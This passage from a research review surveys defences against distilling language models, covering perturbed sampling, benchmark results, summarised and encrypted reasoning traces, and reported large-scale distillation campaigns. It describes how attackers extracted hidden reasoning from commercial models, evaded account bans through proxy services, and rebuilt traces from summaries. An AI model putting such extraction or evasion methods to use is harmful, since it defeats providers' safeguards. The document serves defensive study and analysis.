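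To train the adapter, the provider adjusts a proxy model's weights so that it predicts the target's traces slightly worse, then records the proxy's new token probabilities. The adapter learns to move the target's probabilities towards these, but only among the 50 tokens to which the altered proxy gives the highest probability, and mainly where that proxy's predictions are uncertain. Two other terms in the training loss keep the adapter's predictions close to the target's original ones and to those of one of the target's middle layers, which helps the text stay fluent.

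Preserving quality can conflict with defending against copying, so at each step the provider starts with the update that preserves quality and changes it just enough to make a set amount of progress on the defence. The researchers prove that their formula finds the smallest such change. The proof covers one small step in training the adapter and doesn't establish how good an attacker's copy will be.

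The proxy isn't needed once training ends. The protected target generated 708 tokens per second, compared with 829 without a defence and 465 with antidistillation sampling. The next table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini scored fluency from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right.

| Method | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
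| CALA, mild | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mild | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| CALA, stronger | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| Antidistillation sampling, stronger | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| CALA, strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

Without any distillation, the copy scored 43.5%. CALA's output is clearly easier to read than antidistillation sampling's at the same accuracy. But at the mild setting, the only one most customers would accept, the copy scored 1.4 points lower than with no defence, which is within the variation between runs. To make copying pointless, the provider had to let the target model's accuracy fall to 68%.

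Fluent text can still be recognisable. The researchers let an attacker discard the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity. At the stronger setting, the CALA copy's score recovered from 47.3% to 51.8% in a single run, slightly above that of the copy trained on filtered antidistillation text (50.0%).

The researchers also read 100 traces generated at about 79% target accuracy, without knowing which method had produced each one. They found 36 of 50 CALA traces fully correct, consistent and complete, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 42 CALA traces with a correct final answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning, which a customer who checks only the answer would miss.

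### DistillGuard: nine simple defences

The researchers who proposed these methods also tested them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simple defences under the same conditions. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a capable assistant. The target answered 10,000 prompts once each, with 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a copy on each version.

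The defences paraphrased every answer, replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, removed the reasoning, or cut answers short. The table shows the copy's scores on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval+ (164 Python problems) and MT-Bench (conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10). The last column gives the average drop in the target's own scores after the defence.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Loss to customers |
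|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrase, mild | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrase, strong | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
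| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hindered copying, and it did so only in mathematics. Most other differences could be noise, since a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, and the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% in Python comes from four problems. Giving wrong answers made the copy slightly worse at conversation, but when 30% of answers were wrong, the target's own mathematics score also fell by 23.5%. Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off, because it broke some of the code that customers received and barely affected the copy.

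The harm from removing the reasoning looks overstated. The target's own MATH-500 score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the steps from a finished answer shouldn't change whether the result is right. The deletion probably removed many of the final answers too. If so, the copy also trained on damaged answers, and they caused part of its drop.

In Jiang's test, as in most such tests, the attacker could send each prompt only once and could not filter the answers, so the wrong ones stayed in the training data.

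### The lifecycle benchmark: six ways of copying

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the attack as well as the defence. The simplest attack trains the copy directly on the target's answers. A second wraps the questions in templates and cleans up the replies, and a third expands a few starting questions with follow-ups. Two others train the copy on comparisons between its own answers and the target's. The last trains the copy alongside a classifier that learns to tell the two models' answers apart.

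The ten defences have different purposes, so Liu and colleagues did not combine them into one score. Three of them, Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, aim to make answers less useful for training a copy. Three others hide a signal in the answers that a copy should inherit, three look for suspicious queries, and one checks a finished model for signs that it came from the target. In the defence tests, the target was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the copy started from a Qwen model with 7 billion. The standard tests used 1,000 queries, drawn from 12 collections of everyday requests, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

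For each attack, the researchers trained one copy on clean answers and one on protected answers to the same questions, so any difference comes from the defence. A defence's effectiveness varied with the attack, and the ranking of the attacks depended on whether the researchers measured the copy's ability or its similarity to the target. A result against direct training, the main attack in the papers above, may therefore not hold for other attacks.

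The benchmark's two adaptive attacks rewrite protected answers before training, one by paraphrasing them and the other by translating them into French and back. They test whether an attacker can remove a hidden signal and still get a good copy. Weakening the signal could also make the copy less capable and less like the target. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that crude paraphrasing harms the copier, but it doesn't show whether careful rewriting could restore a trace that a provider has deliberately damaged.

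### Where the results agree and conflict

Jiang concludes that rewording an answer without changing its meaning leaves it just as useful for training, but limits the claim to this one experiment. The PART results show that this isn't true of every kind of rewording. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on MATH-500. PART lowered its score from 83.1% to 70.9%, while Jiang's paraphrasing changed it by between −4.4 and +1.6 points.

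The aim of the rewording probably explains much of the difference. Jiang told the paraphraser to keep the answer correct and vary its style, whereas PART reverses the order of the reasoning and Ma and colleagues chose their instruction for the harm it did. Jiang also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the answers contained no long trace full of self-talk for a defence to remove.

In these studies, hiding the reasoning made copies worse at mathematics. In programming, none of Jiang's defences had a clear effect, but PART lowered scores by 2 to 12 points for all five copies trained on 17,000 traces. PART's programming test, LiveCodeBench, is harder for these models than HumanEval+, so a copy may need the reasoning more.

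The same defence can give very different results in different papers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that antidistillation sampling at λ = 0.08 cut the target's GSM8K accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. Libon and colleagues used the same target with strengths up to 0.107, and the target still solved at least 70% of the problems. The strength setting evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every implementation, so TARS's large advantage over antidistillation sampling on GSM8K may partly come from how the researchers ran the older method.

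## Summarised and hidden reasoning in commercial services

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs return the model's final answer unchanged, with a summary in place of the full reasoning. This does not affect customers who read only the answer.

### What the APIs return

Suppose a customer asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. In the full trace, the model might divide 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 by 5, get remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, find that the remainders repeat every four powers, and conclude that the answer is 1 because 100 is a multiple of 4. The summary might leave out these calculations and give only the method: "Found that the remainders repeat every four powers and applied this to 100."

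Javaheri and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning summaries were the shortest of the three and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's sounded more like a person thinking aloud and checking the work.

In a longer conversation, the model needs its own earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's API also sends the customer the trace in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block but returns it with the next message so that Claude has the full context, according to Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking*.

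Agents also write short remarks between actions, for example that a search found three matches and that they will open a certain file next. *Security Deep Dive*, an anonymous analysis of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, describes a similar mechanism for these remarks. The server sends the customer a shortened version with a cryptographic signature, and restores the full text when the signed version comes back.

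### What customers lose

Customers pay for hidden tokens they cannot read. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers need those tokens to trace what happened in complex automated tasks. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. An agent that has misunderstood an instruction might write that it plans to empty a folder several steps before it does so. A customer who sees only the summary "preparing the workspace" would learn of the mistake after losing the files.

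A customer loses more when the summary leaves out more. In the tests of PART described above, summaries dropped most of the fragments in the original traces. A customer checking the remainder of 7^100 can fill in the missing steps in a minute, but one who wants to know why a model rejected four explanations for a software fault before choosing a fifth may find only the fifth in the summary.

Summaries do help protect users' privacy. Javaheri and colleagues cite work reporting that summaries stop models from leaking sensitive information such as memorised passwords and API keys.

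### The campaigns that companies report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and politically sensitive answers reworded to pass censorship |
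| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Summarising the reasoning would have hindered only part of this. A laboratory that uses Claude to grade its own model's answers needs only the grades, and one that wants to copy tool use can record which tools Claude calls and in what order. However, Anthropic reported that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

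When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Some of the accounts belonged to commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their pattern of sending tens of thousands of variations of a harmless-looking prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

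In September, OpenAI described a campaign aimed specifically at the hidden traces and dated its first activity to early July 2026 (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). The operators obtained protected reasoning through their interactions with the models, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

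The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

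Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Javaheri and colleagues also note that earlier allegations about R1 drew a rebuttal and then resurfaced. The evidence that somebody collected Claude's and GPT's answers on a large scale is stronger than the evidence about how much those answers contributed to any particular model.

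### Altered answers and decoy tools

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses", a form of output perturbation, when they suspect distillation. But they report in the same advisory that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them.

An alteration therefore has to be small enough to pass those checks and large enough to spoil the training. Tests of antidistillation sampling suggest that this range is narrow. The mildest settings often did little to the copy, and the stronger ones left repetition that a short program could find. Altering answers only for suspected distillers protects most customers, but a customer flagged by mistake gets a subtly wrong answer and is no more likely to notice it than a distiller is.

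*Security Deep Dive* also reports decoy tool definitions in Claude Code. An agent learns which tools it can use, such as one for searching files, from short descriptions in the text it receives. A decoy describes a tool that does not exist. Someone who recorded the traffic to train a copy would collect the decoys along with the real definitions, and the copy might waste steps on calls that fail. Honest customers would see little effect unless the original model also tried to use a decoy. The decoys are reportedly inactive in the public version, so their effect on copying is unknown.

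### Training on full traces and on summaries

How much summaries hinder copying depends on how much better a copy becomes when it learns from the full reasoning trace. OpenAI tested this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, by training two copies from the same base model, one on exact reasoning traces and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see.

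The copy with exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. The training material included traces from a teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. O’Shei adds that the material covered coding and defensive security work, and that the advantage remained after light reinforcement learning.

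OpenAI presents the gap as a reason to hide the traces, because a copy that learns to attack computer systems may not inherit the original's safeguards. The comparison is a fair test of copying by someone who trains on the summaries as they arrive, but an informed attacker would first try to undo the summarising, as the attackers in earlier sections tried to recover clean scores.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries

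Javaheri and colleagues tested such an attacker by giving the summaries and final answers to a weak language model, the "expander", which wrote out a full trace for each. They then trained the copy on these rebuilt traces. A rebuilt trace need not match the hidden one, as long as it shows the copy a workable approach. For example, somebody who knows that the remainders of powers of 7 divided by 5 repeat every four steps can write out 2, 4, 3, 1, whether or not the original model did.

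Their first experiment used open models, so that they could compare the rebuilt traces with the originals:

- The target was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised its traces, describing each step and the key results but leaving out the full derivations.
- The expander was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning.
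- The copy was a Llama base model of the same size.

Straight after distillation, the copy trained on rebuilt traces did worse than the one trained on the originals. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well, and both were clearly better than a copy that had skipped distillation. These results come from MATH-500 and Minerva Math, two sets of hard problems. Javaheri and colleagues left the easier GSM8K problems out of the main comparison because a real distiller would care about hard ones. They also report that the copy trained on rebuilt traces sometimes lost more of its existing skill on GSM8K, so leaving those problems out makes the rebuilt traces look somewhat better.

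The second experiment used real summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Attackers and researchers have extracted protected reasoning from commercial models, and Javaheri and colleagues obtained full hidden traces from the Claude and GPT models to measure how good the rebuilt ones were. They could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the weakness. After reinforcement learning, the copies trained on rebuilt traces again performed about as well as those trained on the hidden ones. The researchers told all three companies, which agreed to publication.

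Researchers have concluded that a defence probably fails if it leaves enough information to reconstruct an approximate reasoning trace. If customers can learn from a summary how the model solved a problem, so can someone trying to copy the model. The provider could shorten the summary further, but the final answer often contains most of the steps.

Moonshot's reported attempts to reconstruct Claude's traces suggest that companies may already be doing something similar. Javaheri and colleagues consider this plausible, but have little public information about it. They did not optimise their attack, and the expander costs little to run compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

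### Why both results may hold

OpenAI trained its copies on unmodified summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues trained theirs on summaries that another model had expanded. Both teams found that, right after distillation, copies trained on summaries had learned less than copies trained on full traces. Their results differ after further training, possibly in part because they used different amounts of reinforcement learning.

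Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the copy finds on its own. If a copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 128 attempts only 1.3% of the time, so there is usually nothing to strengthen. If a rebuilt trace raises the chance per attempt to 2%, the copy will succeed at least once about 92% of the time. An original trace might raise the chance per attempt to 10%. The advantage of the original trace still shows after a little training, as it did in OpenAI's test, but it may disappear after enough training because the copies made with either kind of trace already had successes to learn from.

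Javaheri and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this division of labour. The usual distillation loss heavily penalises a copy for giving a low probability to anything the target is likely to write, so the copy spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the approaches that work.

How well an expander can reconstruct reasoning from a summary also depends on the subject. In school and competition mathematics, a weak expander can often supply the missing steps, and a program can check the answer. In a long security task, the important information may be why the model looked at one file out of thousands, or what it concluded from a failed attempt. If the summary omits that, a small expander would have to guess. Javaheri and colleagues expect the attack to carry over from mathematics to agents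 because an agent's visible actions between steps also reveal information, but nobody has shown this.

The small size of the copies that Javaheri and colleagues trained could also hide a difference between summaries and full traces. Copies that small may be unable to use the finer detail in a full trace, in which case a summary would serve them just as well. A company with a far larger model might gain from that detail. The researchers also targeted the providers' cheaper models rather than the strongest ones, partly because they could not train larger copies and partly out of concern for safety. They leave open whether the information in summaries differs in an important way between small and large models.

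Summaries therefore appear to make copying take more computation and time. On checkable mathematics, a copier who can pay for reinforcement learning seems to recover the benefit of the full traces. For harder agentic tasks, OpenAI's result gives some evidence that hiding the trace still hinders copying, although it doesn't cover a copier who rebuilds the traces and trains for longer.

### Limits on reusing hidden reasoning

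Summaries protect a model's reasoning only if the full trace stays hidden. Anthropic's API sends customers encrypted thinking blocks, which they send back in later requests. To restrict what customers can do with these blocks, the API now returns an error if the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools or earlier messages differ from those that produced a block.

The rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four older models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse from them.

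On some models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only the account that created a block of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for distillers whose account Anthropic has banned to continue their collected transcripts on a new one. It also protects honest users who accidentally publish a transcript, since the encrypted reasoning may contain private information.

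O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API also drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if the user edits that message. Classifiers scan outputs for leaked reasoning before the caller receives them. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about two tries per success against the older model and 500 against the newer one. These rates cover only the attacks that OpenAI tried, in which 新智元 says six AI models took turns as the attacker. A human who finds a new method could do better.

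### What the limits cost developers

When a coding agent runs for hundreds of steps, the conversation eventually gets too long, so the developer's software replaces the older messages with a short summary and keeps the recent ones. This is called compaction. It changes the messages that came before the recent thinking blocks, so the next request fails under Anthropic's rule.

The developer can tell the API to drop the affected blocks. The request then goes through, but Claude no longer has access to its earlier reasoning and may have to repeat it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for, and recommends it only as a stopgap. The alternative is to rewrite the software around Anthropic's own compaction feature, which was still in beta. Developers who insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools partway through a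 session may also have to modify their software.

The burden falls on people who build their own agents. Users of Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude website do not need to do anything, although switching accounts during a Claude Code session makes the next reply slower and uses more tokens. Keeping the conversation unchanged also lets the API reuse text it has already processed, which lowers the price and the waiting time.

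Banning distillers also costs the provider sales, because they buy tokens and subscriptions like other customers. The US agencies report that they buy premium subscriptions in bulk. Javaheri and colleagues expect competition to limit how strongly providers defend their models, because users would choose a good model with weak defences over a well-defended one that is harder to use.

### The fall in harvested reasoning

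Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is also a 90 to 99% reduction.

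This measures how much text the attackers obtained, not how good their copies became. If distillers at the scale of the February campaigns kept 1% of their 16 million exchanges, they would still have 160,000, more than the larger of the two training sets in the PART experiments. The copies in those experiments were small academic ones, and a company trying to match a frontier model would want far more data. But a copy probably learns more from the first traces than from later ones, so cutting the data by 99% would likely reduce what the copy gains by much less.

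Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects, so the total would appear to fall if a distiller moved to a route the company hasn't found. A distiller who instead rebuilt the hidden traces from summaries would extract no protected reasoning, yet might end up with a copy about as good, if the results of Javaheri and colleagues hold at a larger scale.

The safeguards include classifiers that try to recognise and block extraction attempts. According to 杨's Chinese news item *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026), Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1% and compares the system's robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. That false-positive rate is far below the share of honest queries that adaptive misinformation spoiled in the flower test.

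If the classifier's false-positive rate applies to requests, a provider that handles 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. If one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the classifier catches all of those, about half of the flagged requests could be honest. Customers can complain about a blocked request or rephrase it, but they can't do this when the provider quietly alters the answer, as the US agencies recommend for suspects.

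Both companies also ban accounts in bulk. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to 杨. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands a week and removes whole networks at once, 新智元 reports. One proxy service alone ran more than 20,000 accounts in February, so distillers can evidently replace accounts in such numbers, although each replacement takes time and money. When a company removes a network, it also cuts off unrelated customers whose requests the proxy had mixed with the distillers' requests.

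Bans of this kind depend on linking queries across accounts, and the covert-learning results described earlier show that this cannot always work. Javaheri and colleagues nevertheless think that examining groups of related queries is more promising than altering single answers, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a copier. They also think that refusing a whole subject can be justified if the danger is great enough. Anthropic's safeguards kept Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly defeated one rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. The safeguards also denied answers to every customer with a legitimate reason to ask.
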